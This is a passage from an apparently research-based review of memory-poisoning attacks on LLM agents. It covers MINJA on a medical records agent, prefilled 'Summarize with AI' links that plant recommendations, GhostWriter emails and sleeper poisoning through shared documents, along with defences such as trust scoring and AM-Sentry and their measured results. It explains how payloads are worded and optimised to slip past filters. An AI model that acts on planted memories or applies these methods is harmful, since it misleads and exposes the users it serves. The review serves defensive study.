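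Even the hardest of these conditions favored the attacker. The attacker sent 15 questions in five versions each, or 75 messages, and EHRAgent stored every run. The attacker could therefore have written up to 75 of about 180 records in the largest memory and nearly three-quarters of those in the smallest. The ordinary questions also never mentioned the victim, patient A, so when the doctor asked about A, the only records about A were the attacker's.

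One poisoning attack can also interfere with another. When the memory had already been through a poisoning campaign with a different pair, attack success was 30% instead of 50% for one MIMIC-III pair and 70% instead of 86.7% for one eICU pair.

### The January 2026 retest

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026), Sunil, Sinha and colleagues tested memory poisoning when the memory already contains correct answers about the victim. They used one pair of patients and one question, about the length of a stay in intensive care, and wrote 50 versions of the indication prompt. They ran the tests on GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B.

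In the starting condition, the memory was empty, the attacker sent two messages and the agent retrieved up to three records. The researchers then added six correct records, four of them general medical questions and two about the victim patient. In the last two conditions, the attacker sent four messages and the agent retrieved more records.

| Correct records at the start | Attack messages | Records retrieved | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama 3.1 8B |
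|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 62% | 52.94% |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 6.67% | 0% |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 20% | 13.33% |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 38% | 27.27% |

Six correct records in memory cut the attack's success from a majority of cases to almost none. Doubling the number of attack messages made no significant difference on its own. Retrieving more records made the attack work again. An agent that retrieves ten records reads its entire memory, six correct and four poisoned, so the correct records can't crowd out the poisoned ones. Even then, the agent followed the poisoned examples well under half the time.

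Sunil and colleagues conclude that hospital systems with millions of records would be very hard to poison this way, but the experiment supports only a narrower claim, that earlier clean records about the same patient can offer protection. Two of the six records concerned the same patient, and the agent ranked records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes that turn one question into another. A clean question about patient A is closer in spelling to an earlier clean question about A than to one with an indication prompt attached. A hospital with a million records could have none about a patient admitted this morning, and the 2025 eICU results suggest that many unrelated records may offer little protection.

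The retest also used a weaker attack. Dong and colleagues shorten the prompt until the memory stores a plain question with the false reasoning. In the retest, both attack messages still contained some of the added text, and the first clean question was the test itself. The records most likely to resemble an ordinary question therefore never entered the memory. The attacker also sent two to four messages, compared with 75 for a single pair in the original. Neither experiment covers the case that matters most in practice, in which a persistent attacker targets a patient about whom staff have already asked many questions.

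The retest uses the name "injection success rate" for a different measure. For GPT-4o-mini it tracks whether the poisoned record reaches the model's input, which is why it fell from 100% to 26.67% when other records competed for the space. For Llama the paper describes it as the model accepting the poison into memory, and it stayed at 99.95% while attack success was zero. Fifty prompts can only yield multiples of 2%, so rates such as 52.94% must come from some other number of runs. The patient numbers have the format used in eICU, although the paper names MIMIC-III as its data, so it is unclear which of the original results is the right comparison. The large drop within the retest does not depend on any of these details.

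### Filters on questions and trust scores on records

Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o read the attacker's questions and flag suspicious ones. One prompt described the trick of moving one patient's data under another, and the other asked in general terms whether the input might be risky. They measured false alarms for the general prompt on 50 harmless questions per agent.

| Agent | Caught by the specific prompt | Caught by the general prompt | False alarms, general prompt |
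|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, MIMIC-III | 131 of 135 | 123 of 135 | 34 of 50 |
| EHRAgent, eICU | 130 of 135 | 121 of 135 | 3 of 50 |
| Shopping agent | 0 of 135 | 53 of 135 | 0 of 50 |
| Exam agent | 0 of 90 | 29 of 90 | 2 of 50 |

The specific prompt was useless against any trick it did not describe. The general one would be unworkable on MIMIC-III, where it flagged two-thirds of harmless questions, and it missed most attacks on the shopping and exam agents. Dong and colleagues take this as evidence that detection fails, but on eICU the general prompt caught nine attacks in ten and raised three false alarms in 50. A filter that accurate might do more good than its catch rate suggests, because each shortened message depends on the record before it, so blocking early messages could make later ones fail, though the paper does not test this.

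They also considered searching the embeddings of stored records for poisoned ones. Poisoned and ordinary records overlapped too much for a similarity filter to separate them, which is unsurprising since the attack aims to make the questions look ordinary.

Sunil and colleagues tried to judge the records by other signs. A guard using the same model as the agent checked each question and answer. The software then gave every candidate record a trust score between 0 and 1, based on the safety of the generated program, its relevance to the question, the presence of known poisoning phrases and whether the answer was right. Only high-scoring records entered the memory, and their scores decayed over time. The test set contained 101 poisoned questions.

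With GPT-4o-mini the defence rejected all 23 records that reached it, including harmless ones, so the memory stayed empty and the agent got no benefit from having one. With Gemini 2.0 Flash it accepted 82 of 151 records, 54 of them poisoned, and gave all 82 a perfect score. Filtering again at retrieval would not have removed the poisoned records, because they scored far above the threshold. The scoring also had access to the correct answers in the test data, an advantage that a working hospital system would not have. These results cover only what the software stored, so they do not show how many later answers would have been wrong.

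### Later runs and newer models

The models in these experiments belong to the GPT-4 generation, but Dong and colleagues also ran the exam agent on DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length. They report that every injection worked and that attack success was over 90%. They also tried Llama 2 7B, but on the two pairs they describe, it answered fewer than 20% of the four-choice questions correctly, which is worse than guessing. They drew no conclusions about its security.

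*MAFIA*, an August 2026 paper on a different query-only attack, includes what appears to be a new run of MINJA on EHRAgent and MIMIC-III. It reports an injection success rate of 84.57% and an attack success rate of 60.09%, close to the original 57.0%. An audit step that detected 68.40% of MINJA's attempts cut attack success to 8.41%.

In *From Attack Success to Attack Severity*, Zou, Liang and colleagues (2026) used MINJA as a baseline on tasks unrelated to hospital records. The tasks came from AgentDojo, which simulates office work, banking and similar jobs that need tools, and τ³-bench, which simulates airline and retail customer service. They counted an attack as successful when the agent completed a task with a clean memory but failed it with a poisoned one.

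With GPT-4o, MINJA succeeded in 13.6% of cases on AgentDojo and 60.0% on τ³-bench. With Llama 3.1 70B, the rates were 27.8% and 43.3%. These rates are not comparable with the 76.8%, because a task can fail in a way the attacker did not want. Zou and colleagues also tested six kinds of memory, including summaries, user profiles and graphs. Several of these do not keep a question and its reasoning together as an example to imitate, which may explain part of the gap. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the average outcome was no worse with the poisoned memory than with the clean one, so some tasks that failed with the clean memory must have gone better with the poisoned one.

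Their results also cast doubt on how discreet the attack is. MINJA reduced performance on tasks unrelated to the target by 7.2 to 9.3 percentage points. This was the largest estimated drop among the seven attacks in all four combinations of model and benchmark, though the intervals overlap with those of some other attacks. Dong and colleagues had found almost no such drop outside the exam agent.

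The evidence on the newest models comes mainly from attacks that do not use ordinary questions. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model from 2026, with a payload delivered in a tool's reply, and all five memory systems in their benchmark were susceptible. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) planted a rule through a document and recorded separately whether each of 29 hosted models saved the rule and whether it obeyed it. Most models that saved the rule later acted on it in at least some runs. Neither study shows whether a 2026 model would copy a false link from its own past answers.

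There are reasons to expect either result. MINJA's attacker writes in the user turn, where Sehwag and colleagues found that even strong models often follow planted goals. But the attacker's text reaches the later user inside an example that the software has retrieved, and nobody has measured how much authority current models give to such examples. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) presents a related attack that inserts forged reasoning into an agent's records, but it does not compare its rates with MINJA's because the two attacks assume different access and define success differently.

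### Who shares a memory

The attack described above depends on the attacker and the victim using the same memory store. Dong and colleagues call this design common and cite several agent frameworks that use it. Their consumer example, the ChatGPT setting "Improve the model for everyone", is weaker. They present it as a way for users to share saved memories, but it concerns the use of people's data to improve OpenAI's models and does not put one person's memories into another person's conversation.

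The better examples are agents that work for an organisation. Sunil and colleagues describe a medical agent whose doctors and nurses pool their queries so that each can benefit from the others'. Developers are also building shared memory on purpose. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) presents ShareMem, a system that passes reusable experience between users but keeps personal preferences separate. The paper calls for consent and safeguards against unintended sharing. Separating the two kinds of memory protects privacy, but a poisoned record of how to look up a patient would probably count as experience and be shared with every user.

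A shared memory can also expose a user's records to other people. Lin and colleagues describe research that traced such leaks to retrieval from a common store. The same retrieval brings other people's records to the user.

Giving each user a separate memory blocks MINJA's route, but users lose what they could have learned from each other. A private memory can still take in false entries about its owner, for instance from a document the owner asks the agent to read. Dong and colleagues object that an attacker could get around separate memories by taking over or impersonating an account, and they are right that this is easier than breaking into the system itself. But the attacker would need the account of the person they want to harm, whereas any account will do with a shared memory.

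## Links and messages that tell an assistant what to remember

An attacker does not need access to a victim's account if the victim sends the attacker's message. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that companies were doing this with web links, often behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the reader's own assistant, such as Copilot or ChatGPT, with a message already written. The message contained instructions to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft calls this AI recommendation poisoning.

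The link carries the message in a parameter, usually named "q", at the end of its address, and the assistant's site copies that text into the chat box. Once sent, the text sits in the user turn with the same markers as anything the user typed, so the model cannot tell that a marketing department wrote it. This makes it a direct prompt injection, although the user is the target and may have read none of it.

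Syed and Yasaei found that models follow planted instructions most often in the user turn, which favors the attacker here. Training a model to distrust documents and tool output does not help, because this text arrives as neither. Microsoft says Copilot's safeguards include separating user instructions from external content, but software that separates text by where it arrives would treat the planted request as the user's own. The request also looks ordinary, because people do ask assistants to remember which sources they like.

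### Over 50 prompts from 31 companies

Microsoft's researchers spent 60 days reviewing AI-related links in email traffic and found over 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. An AI-generated incident database entry from the OECD, *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), wrongly gives the number of companies as over 50, which is the number of prompts.

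All the companies were real businesses, many of the websites looked professional, and one company sold security products. The most aggressive prompts put whole passages of marketing copy into the assistant's memory. Microsoft traced the trend to free tools such as CiteMET, a package of ready-made button code promoted as a way for websites to "build presence in AI memory".

These figures count attempts. Microsoft does not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the request or how many later answers changed, so we cannot calculate an injection rate or an execution rate from them. It says only that the effect varied between assistants and over time. Its only example of the full sequence, ending with the site in the assistant's list of saved memories, uses a fictional website. The method also misses any button whose link nobody emailed. Microsoft reasonably infers from the variety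 of cases that the technique is already widespread, but this does not measure how common it is.

Even a saved preference for a blog could be risky, Microsoft points out, because many of these sites have comment sections and an assistant that treats a site as authoritative might also trust what strangers post there. Microsoft suggests that organisations search their email for assistant links containing words such as "remember" or "trusted source". This search would catch the prompts Microsoft found, but it could miss a link that only asks for a summary of a page whose text contains the malicious instructions.

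The weakness existed before the buttons did. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger described in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* how a shared document, an uploaded image or a web page could make ChatGPT save false memories. OpenAI later closed a leak that let such memories send out the user's chats, but untrusted pages could still save memories after the fix, according to Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*.

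### Filling the box and sending the message

A prefilled link is most dangerous when the assistant sends the message as soon as the page loads. If the site only fills the box, the user has to press Enter and may notice the extra request first. Vendors have mostly changed this sending step.

The security company Tenable found that ChatGPT submitted the text in a link as a prompt without confirmation, including a request to save something to memory. According to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025), it reported this to OpenAI on 15 April 2025, and OpenAI said on 30 April that every user had a fix. Tenable found on 6 May that the problem persisted. On 11 July OpenAI replied that it had added protections against automatic sending, which rely on a label that browsers attach to each request to show whether the click came from another site.

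Users' accounts suggest that ChatGPT no longer sends prompts from links automatically. In *It's Dead Jim?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user who had made ChatGPT their browser's search engine complains that such links now only open a prompt box. On 31 January 2026, eeriemyxi (2026) wrote in the description of a browser script, *ChatGPT Auto Submit Query*, that ChatGPT fills in the text but deliberately does not send it, for security reasons. The script sends it automatically, so anyone who installs it gives up that protection. Neither account is official. If they are right, Microsoft's description of prompts that run automatically on a click was already out of date for ChatGPT when it appeared.

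**Anthropic.** Claude's site doesn't send a prompt from a link until the user presses Enter. In March 2026, however, Oasis Security disclosed that a link could include text the user would not see in the box (SecurityBuzz, *Researchers Say Claude Flaws Could Be Chained to Silently Exfiltrate User Data*). The researchers used the hidden text to steal conversation data, but the same trick could have hidden a request to remember something. Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* says that Anthropic had fixed the hidden-text flaw and was still working on the others in the chain.

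The consumer version of Microsoft Copilot also ran the text in a link immediately, and researchers at Varonis used this to make it send personal data to an outside server. They reported the flaw in August 2025, and Microsoft had patched it by 13 January 2026, according to Windows Central (2026). A June 2026 update to Varonis' *Reprompt* describes a similar attack on Copilot Enterprise Search. Microsoft's February report mentions filters for known injection patterns and controls that let users view and delete memories. It also mentions that several previously reported behaviours could no longer be reproduced, but it does not state whether Copilot still sends a prefilled message automatically.

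Microsoft also lists prefilled links for Perplexity and Grok but doesn't describe any changes by their makers. LibreChat, an open-source chat application, fills in the message box by default and also sends the message if the link includes an extra parameter, according to its *Query Parameters* documentation. Whoever writes the link can add that parameter, so protection depends on whether the administrator has turned off automatic sending.

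A confirmation step helps only people who check what they are sending. Someone who clicked a button for a summary expects to see a request for one, and may press Enter without reading to the end of the message.

### What an agent agrees to save

After the message is sent, the agent's rules for writing memory determine whether any of it lasts. Dash and colleagues did not test prefilled links, because their attacker cannot write in the user turn. Their experiments do show how much those rules matter, and how the rules differ for three kinds of memory:

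- Factual memory holds statements about the user or the surroundings. The kitchen shop's agent might note that a customer prefers email to phone calls.
- Experience memory holds past jobs and how they turned out, such as a refund for a chipped jug that went through after the customer sent a photo.
- Procedural memory holds sets of steps that the agent loads and follows, such as a routine for handling returns.

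Explicit requests and summaries usually add facts to an agent's memory, while a standing policy on saving can add either facts or records of past jobs. Some agents also revise their procedures after each use. These agents treat a harmful step as proven if it runs without error, and later steps may come to depend on it.

Dash and colleagues ran 3,240 test cases on OpenClaw and Hermes, both using the open model GPT-OSS-120B and their default memory settings. Each case hid a payload in material the agent processed for the user, such as an email, a file or a web page. After the session, a judge model checked the memory store for the planted instruction. A new session then asked a related question, and the judge checked whether the response reflected the instruction. The second rate in each pair below covers only the cases where the agent saved the payload.

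| Payload | Route into memory | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: used, if saved | Hermes: saved | Hermes: used, if saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An order to remember something | Explicit request | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
| An order that takes effect when the user says something like "yes" | Explicit request | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| One claim repeated through the text | Summary | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
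| A false fact with no order | Standing policy | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
| An invented record of a past job | Standing policy | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
| A task that teaches a harmful step | New procedure | Not supported | Not supported | 58.33% | 61.67% |

Multiplying each pair gives the share of all cases in which the agent both saved the payload and used it. Averaged over attack types, that share is about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Both agents ran the same model, so the difference comes from the software around it. Hermes has a more permissive policy on saving and condenses its memory once it reaches 2,200 characters. It also copies its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw reads memory only when the agent calls a search tool.

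When memory is copied into the system prompt, text from a stranger's web page reappears in the part of the input that developers intend the model to give the highest priority. This placement probably accounts for much of the gap in use between the two agents, although Dash and colleagues did not test it separately.

In the table, the order that waits for the user to say "yes" is the closest match to a prefilled link. OpenClaw saved it nearly four times as often as the plain order. The user's reply has nothing to do with memory, but it makes the user seem to have agreed to the instruction. The two kinds of payload also differ in wording and timing, so this apparent consent may not explain the whole increase.

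In the email, chat and web cases, the researchers gave the agent the payload in a labelled block and told it to treat the block as untrusted data. Agents that fetch this material themselves usually get no such warning, so real rates could be higher. Rates could also be higher or lower with a different model.

Dash and colleagues then tested four existing prompt-injection guardrails on the same kinds of payload. PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter language model as its filter, did best and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs. It caught 84.44% of payloads with recognisable commands or patterns but only 42.50% of those that read like ordinary facts, records or tasks. Adapting it to memory attacks lowered its overall detection rate from 67.67% to 61.60%.

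### GhostWriter: an email that becomes a memory

In OpenClaw and Hermes, the model has some control over what is saved, but many memory systems keep almost everything. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tested how this affects a personal assistant that reads its owner's email and calendar. In the paper's attack, GhostWriter, the attacker sends a message that the assistant processes on arrival and saves to memory, without the owner clicking anything.

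In one scenario, an email that appears to come from a client's service team says that a new colleague now handles records and asks the reader to include her on proposals and contracts. When the owner asks the assistant to send a proposal weeks later, it finds the note and copies in the attacker. Torres and colleagues wrote a "descriptive" version of each payload, like this polite notice, and a "directive" version that gives the same instruction as an order. The attacker's goals were to plant wrong information, draw out private details, copy correspondence to an outsider or make the assistant exceed its authority.

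The assistant has to retrieve the note when its owner makes the matching request, so before sending the email, the attacker rewrites it until its embedding is close to those of typical office messages on the same subject, taken from a public archive such as the Enron emails. The attacker's embedding model differed from the one the assistants used, so the method did not require inside knowledge of the assistant.

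Torres and colleagues combined five memory systems (A-Mem, Mem0, ExpeL, Letta and MemoryOS) with four models. They ran the small Llama 3.1 8B on their own workstation and used Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash through the makers' services. Each assistant first built up its memory from 32 invented emails and calendar events covering five working days. The researchers then ran 16 attack scenarios five times each, resetting the memory before every scenario.

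On average, the payload survived in memory in about 98% of trials. This is much higher than any rate Dash and colleagues measured, mostly because these assistants store incoming messages by default, so nobody has to persuade them to. The few failures came from Mem0 and ExpeL, which rewrite messages before saving them and sometimes drop the payload.

The assistants acted on the planted memory in about 60% of cases. Torres and colleagues call this the rate "after retrieval", so it is unclear whether they counted every trial or only those in which the assistant found the memory. Assistants using GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek found it about 94% of the time, so the distinction matters little for those models.

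ExpeL had the lowest execution rates, from 28% to 63% depending on the model. It stores past jobs as examples, and Torres and colleagues suggest that a model treats an example as less binding than a fact. But MINJA also worked through examples and was very effective on some agents, so storing examples does not in itself protect an agent. Some rates were low partly because the agent often failed to carry out the owner's request at all, as with MemoryOS with Llama, which acted on the payload 42% of the time.

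The wording of the email affects how often assistants act on what they save. They saved a standard prompt-injection payload from AgentDojo about as often as the GhostWriter payloads, but acted on it in later sessions only 0% to 16.7% of the time, because later requests seldom caused them to recall it.

The descriptive payloads also got past filters. PromptArmor, this time using GPT-5.4-mini, flagged 85% of the directive payloads and 6% of the descriptive ones. DataFilter, a smaller model trained to detect injections, flagged neither kind. These results agree with those of Dash and colleagues and have the same cause, which is that an email announcing a new coworker looks the same whether or not the coworker exists.

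### AM-Sentry: checks before saving and after retrieval

Because the text alone provides so little evidence, Torres and colleagues built AM-Sentry, a defence that also considers who sent it. AM-Sentry applies a policy when the assistant is about to save something and, optionally, screens memories when the assistant retrieves them. The policy has three levels of strictness. At the loosest, a judge model decides only whether the information might be useful later.

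At the middle level, the judge gives each candidate memory four scores between 0 and 1. Origin runs from 1.0 for a statement by the user, through 0.8 for an internal email, to 0.2 for an untrusted email. Type is 1.0 for an instruction, 0.7 for a workflow, 0.5 for a preference, 0.1 for contact information and 0 for a fact. The other two are trust (how reliable the information seems) and utility (how much later tasks are likely to need it). Ordinary code then combines the scores:

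- usefulness = 0.6 × utility + 0.4 × trust
- vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

The assistant saves the memory if usefulness is above 0.4 and vulnerability is below 0.6. An instruction in an untrusted email has a vulnerability of 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.8, so the policy rejects it. If the same sender instead falsely claimed that a client had a new email address, the judge would class this as contact information, with a vulnerability of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. If the judge considered the address essential, usefulness would be at least 0.6 even with a trust score of zero, and the assistant would save the false address. The formula therefore guards mainly against commands and lets data poisoning through easily. That fits the results for the descriptive payloads, where this level still let through 70–84% with Gemini and at least 71% with GPT-5.4-mini.

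The strictest level uses seven scores and rejects a memory outright if it seems likely to change the assistant's behaviour in a harmful way. The other scores include ones for the source, contradictions with other memories and whether anyone could verify the claim. A second judge then checks the scores and the source information for signs that the payload manipulated the first judge.

The retrieval screen checks each memory again before it reaches the assistant. It removes memories that are irrelevant to the request, contradict trusted information, make unverifiable claims from untrusted sources or contain instructions, though it keeps instructions from a trusted source. These are the results against descriptive payloads:

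| Defence | Models | Planted memory saved | Assistant acted on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All four, average | About 98% | About 60% |
| A-MAC, an existing filter that considers only usefulness | Average | 84% | Not reported |
| Strictest policy plus retrieval screen | GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek, Gemini | 15% | Under 12% |
| Strictest policy plus retrieval screen | Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 20% |

The policy provided most of the protection for the three hosted models. If assistants act on roughly 60% of the planted memories they hold, saving only 15% would bring the execution rate down to about 9% without a screen. Torres and colleagues do not report execution rates for the strictest policy alone, so the screen's added effect on these models is unknown. The screen clearly mattered for Llama, which handled the long checklist badly and saved most of the payloads. It also brought the two looser policies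 to a similar level of protection.

To measure any harm to ordinary use, the researchers tested whether each assistant could recall events from the invented week and carry out tasks based on them, including events that had changed since the first message. Changed events are a sensible test because a genuine notice that a meeting has moved has the same form as an attack. With A-Mem, the score for how closely answers matched a reference fell by only 0.01 to 0.04 for most models, and tool choice stayed about as accurate.

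Performance fell more in other tests. Llama rejected many legitimate memories, and its scores dropped further as the policy grew stricter. ExpeL also tended to do worse under stricter policies. Torres and colleagues report averages, which could hide losses on the changed events, and they do not count the time and money spent on the additional model calls.

They chose the weights in the formulas by intuition, and the attackers in their tests knew nothing about the defence. A real attacker who knew about it could rephrase an instruction as contact information, as in the example above, or imitate an internal sender. The tests covered only email and calendar invitations.

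Prefilled links would be a harder case for the middle policy. A request to remember a company as a trusted source arrives as a statement by the user, so its origin score is 1.0 and its vulnerability is zero whatever it contains. The strictest level could still reject it for trying to change the assistant's behaviour, but might then also reject users' real preferences. Software can often tell that a message came from a link on another site, and OpenAI already uses this information to decide whether to send the message. The judge could use the same information to give the message an origin score of 0.2. The middle policy would then reject the request if the judge classed it as an instruction (0.8), but still save it if the judge classed it as a preference (0.4).

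## False memories planted through shared documents

People routinely give their assistants documents that somebody else wrote, such as contracts, reports, source code and saved web pages. A payload in one of these can make the assistant save something false about the person who shared it. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published an early proof of concept in *When AI Remembers Too Much* (2025). It used indirect prompt injection to plant instructions in the long-term memory of an agent on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. Schneider's *Memory poisoning in AI agents* reports that the payload came from a malicious web page.

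A proof of concept shows that an attack can work, but not how often. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, May 2026) reports how often each step succeeded on six models. The paper calls the attack sleeper memory poisoning because the false memory does nothing until a later conversation brings it up.

Suppose the owner of the kitchen-equipment shop gives her assistant a supplier's contract and asks about the notice period. A payload in the file makes the assistant save a note that she wants every finished price list uploaded to an archive at an address the attacker controls. The assistant still answers her question correctly. Three weeks later, in a new conversation, she asks it to finish a price list, and it uploads a copy to the attacker.

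The attacker controls only the document, like the outsider in Dash and colleagues' experiments. The attack doesn't require an account on a shared agent, as MINJA does, or a user to send a message the attacker wrote, as prefilled links do.

### Three rates and their product

Pulipaka and colleagues divide the attack into three stages and measure a rate for each:

- The injection rate is the share of document tests in which the system saves a memory with the attacker's intended meaning. A judge model compares the saved text with the target, so saving something else from the document does not count.
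- The retrieval rate is the share of successfully saved false memories that the system brings into the model's input in a later session.
- The adversarial usage rate is the share of later sessions in which the false memory affects what the assistant does, counting only sessions where the memory is in its input.

Each rate takes the previous stage as given, so multiplying them gives the share of all attempts that succeed from start to finish:

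end-to-end rate = injection rate × retrieval rate × adversarial usage rate

This is exact only if all three rates come from the same cases. Pulipaka and colleagues measured them separately in their main experiments because Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved so few false memories that almost no cases would have been left for the later stages.

### One payload for many documents

The researchers wanted a single payload that would work in any document with any false memory, so they used a fixed frame with a gap for the memory text. They found the wording by automated search. One copy of the open model Kimi-K2.5 proposed frames, a smaller model processed documents containing them, and another copy of Kimi-K2.5 explained the failures. About 200 rounds produced 30 promising frames, and the researchers chose the best by testing them on two Claude models.

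The most successful frame imitates the end of the document, then adds a short request from the user to save something. Pulipaka and colleagues tested 20 versions on 30 cases each to find out which part mattered. Imitating the end of the document changed the average injection rate by less than five percentage points on any of the three models. The wording of the request mattered far more. On GPT-5.4, direct requests to save worked 97.5% of the time, while versions that mentioned the false fact in passing worked 8.3% of the time. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding about writing style.

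The attacker can also rewrite the false memory so that a later search is more likely to find it. A model generated up to 100 paraphrases of each memory, and software kept the one whose embedding was closest to questions the user might ask. A judge model rejected paraphrases that changed the meaning. GhostWriter's emails rely on a similar step.

### Saving by tool and saving by manager

In many assistants, the model saves memories itself by calling a tool. In others, a separate memory manager processes each exchange afterwards and selects what to keep, as in the open-source system Mem0. Pulipaka and colleagues tested both designs.

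The memory manager was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, with instructions adapted from Mem0. It received the user's question and the assistant's reply but not the document, so a false claim could reach memory only if the assistant repeated it in the reply. These tests used a different payload, which asked the assistant to confirm the claim and did not mention saving it.

The injection tests used 700 pairs of a document and a false memory. The documents came from 15 sources, including court decisions, patents, earnings calls, emails and code, and each came with an ordinary question about it. In half of the pairs, the assistant already held some harmless memories. The false memories had two kinds of goal:

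- In 500 pairs, the goal was to change what the assistant says, for example by giving the user a false brand preference, political opinion or medical condition.
- In 200 pairs, the goal was to change what an agent does with its tools, for example by loosening a security setting, altering figures or sending files to an outside address.

| Model | Behaviour, model's own tool | Behaviour, separate manager | Action, model's own tool | Action, separate manager |
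|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

A separate manager lowered every rate, because the assistant had to repeat the claim and the manager then had to judge it worth keeping. The largest fall was for Sonnet 4.6 on behaviour goals, from 64.2% to 13.6%. The manager made little difference for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

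The manager rates also depend on which model is the manager. In a smaller test on 70 documents, the researchers passed the same replies to five different managers. Averaged over the six assistants, the injection rate was 24.3% with Claude Haiku 4.5 as manager and 63.8% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so the main results use the most permissive of the five. Averaged over the five managers, the rate ranged from 11% for Sonnet 4.6 as assistant to 57% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This gap is wider than the one between managers, so when Sonnet 4.6 is included, the figures do not support Pulipaka and colleagues' conclusion that the manager matters more than the assistant.

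Weaker payloads succeed much less often on some models. An earlier payload, which hides the request in a fake customer review, succeeded on behaviour goals in 4.2% of tests on GPT-5.5 with the tool, in none on Sonnet 4.6 and in 79.0% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The automated search therefore made a large difference on the GPT models, which would have looked secure if the researchers had tested only the older attack.

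### How much of Sonnet's resistance comes from the model

Pulipaka and colleagues tried to reproduce each company's product, including its system prompt, its memory tool and how it passes uploaded files to the model. They relied largely on leaked prompts and gave Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro a generic setup. They then swapped setups among three of the models, using 50 behaviour goals and 50 action goals.

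| Model | GPT-style setup | Claude-style setup | Gemini-style setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 46% | 80% |

GPT-5.5 saved nearly every false memory in the GPT-style setup but almost none in the Claude-style setup. In the GPT-style setup, an uploaded document reaches the model as plain text, with nothing marking where it starts or ends. The Claude-style setup puts each document inside labelled tags, and its system prompt warns that stored memories may be malicious. The payload's wording also matches the name of the memory tool in the GPT-style setup, which may account for part of the difference. Because the researchers changed all of these at once, the experiment can't separate their effects.

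The 99.8% rate for GPT-5.5 and the 64.2% rate for Sonnet 4.6 therefore reflect both the model and the software around it. Sonnet 4.6 still appears to have some resistance of its own. In the permissive GPT-style setup, it saved 98% of behaviour goals, about as many as the other two models. But it saved only 56% of action goals, compared with 94% for GPT-5.5 and 100% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

When an attack failed in the tool setup and nothing was saved, Sonnet 4.6 openly refused or pointed out the suspicious text in 41.9% of behaviour cases and 61.2% of action cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 0.4% and 2.0%, and nearly always just answered the user's question. Ignoring a payload without mentioning it keeps the memory clean, but the user doesn't learn that the document is hostile and may share it again.

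### What the memory does in later sessions

In the second half of the study, the researchers ran 400 later-session tests per model, 200 for behaviour goals and 200 for action goals. The document was no longer present, so the attack could work only through the false memory. In half of the tests, the user's request was related to the false memory without revealing it, and in the other half it was unrelated. Behaviour tests were conversations of three to six user turns. In action tests, an agent worked in a simulated OpenClaw workspace with task files and a memory file.

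The researchers created the false memories in these tests by asking each model directly to save them, not by using poisoned documents. They used the text each model saved, because models usually reword what they store. Sonnet 4.6 refused to save 43.5% of the action goals even when the user asked, so in those cases the researchers inserted the wording that another model had saved. The later-session figures therefore measure how a model treats a false memory once it is in the store, including some that the model would not have written.

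A small model, GPT-OSS-20B, chose which memories were relevant to the user's request. It retrieved the false one in 90–98% of related tests and 3–18% of unrelated ones. Usage, which the researchers measured with the false memory already in the input, also depended heavily on the subject:

| Adversarial usage rate by model | Behaviour, related request | Behaviour, unrelated request | Action, related request | Action, unrelated request |
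|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 0% | 83% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54% | 0% | 79% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% | 2% | 60% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 5% | 89% | 17% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 78% | 5% | 82% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85% | 6% | 80% | 11% |

In their introduction, Pulipaka and colleagues describe 60–89% as the rate at which agents retrieve planted memories, but their abstract correctly describes it as the rate at which agents use them. The results table gives that range for usage on related action tasks, where retrieval was 94–98%.

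The channel experiments left open how much a model relies on notes from its own memory. In these tests, the models relied on them a good deal whenever they fitted the task. The researchers' explanation is that a planted preference or workflow rule looks like the context an assistant is supposed to use, so the model can follow it while still doing what the user asked. For example, an instruction to upload finished price lists makes sense during work on a price list, but is easy to ignore when the user wants help with a holiday rota.

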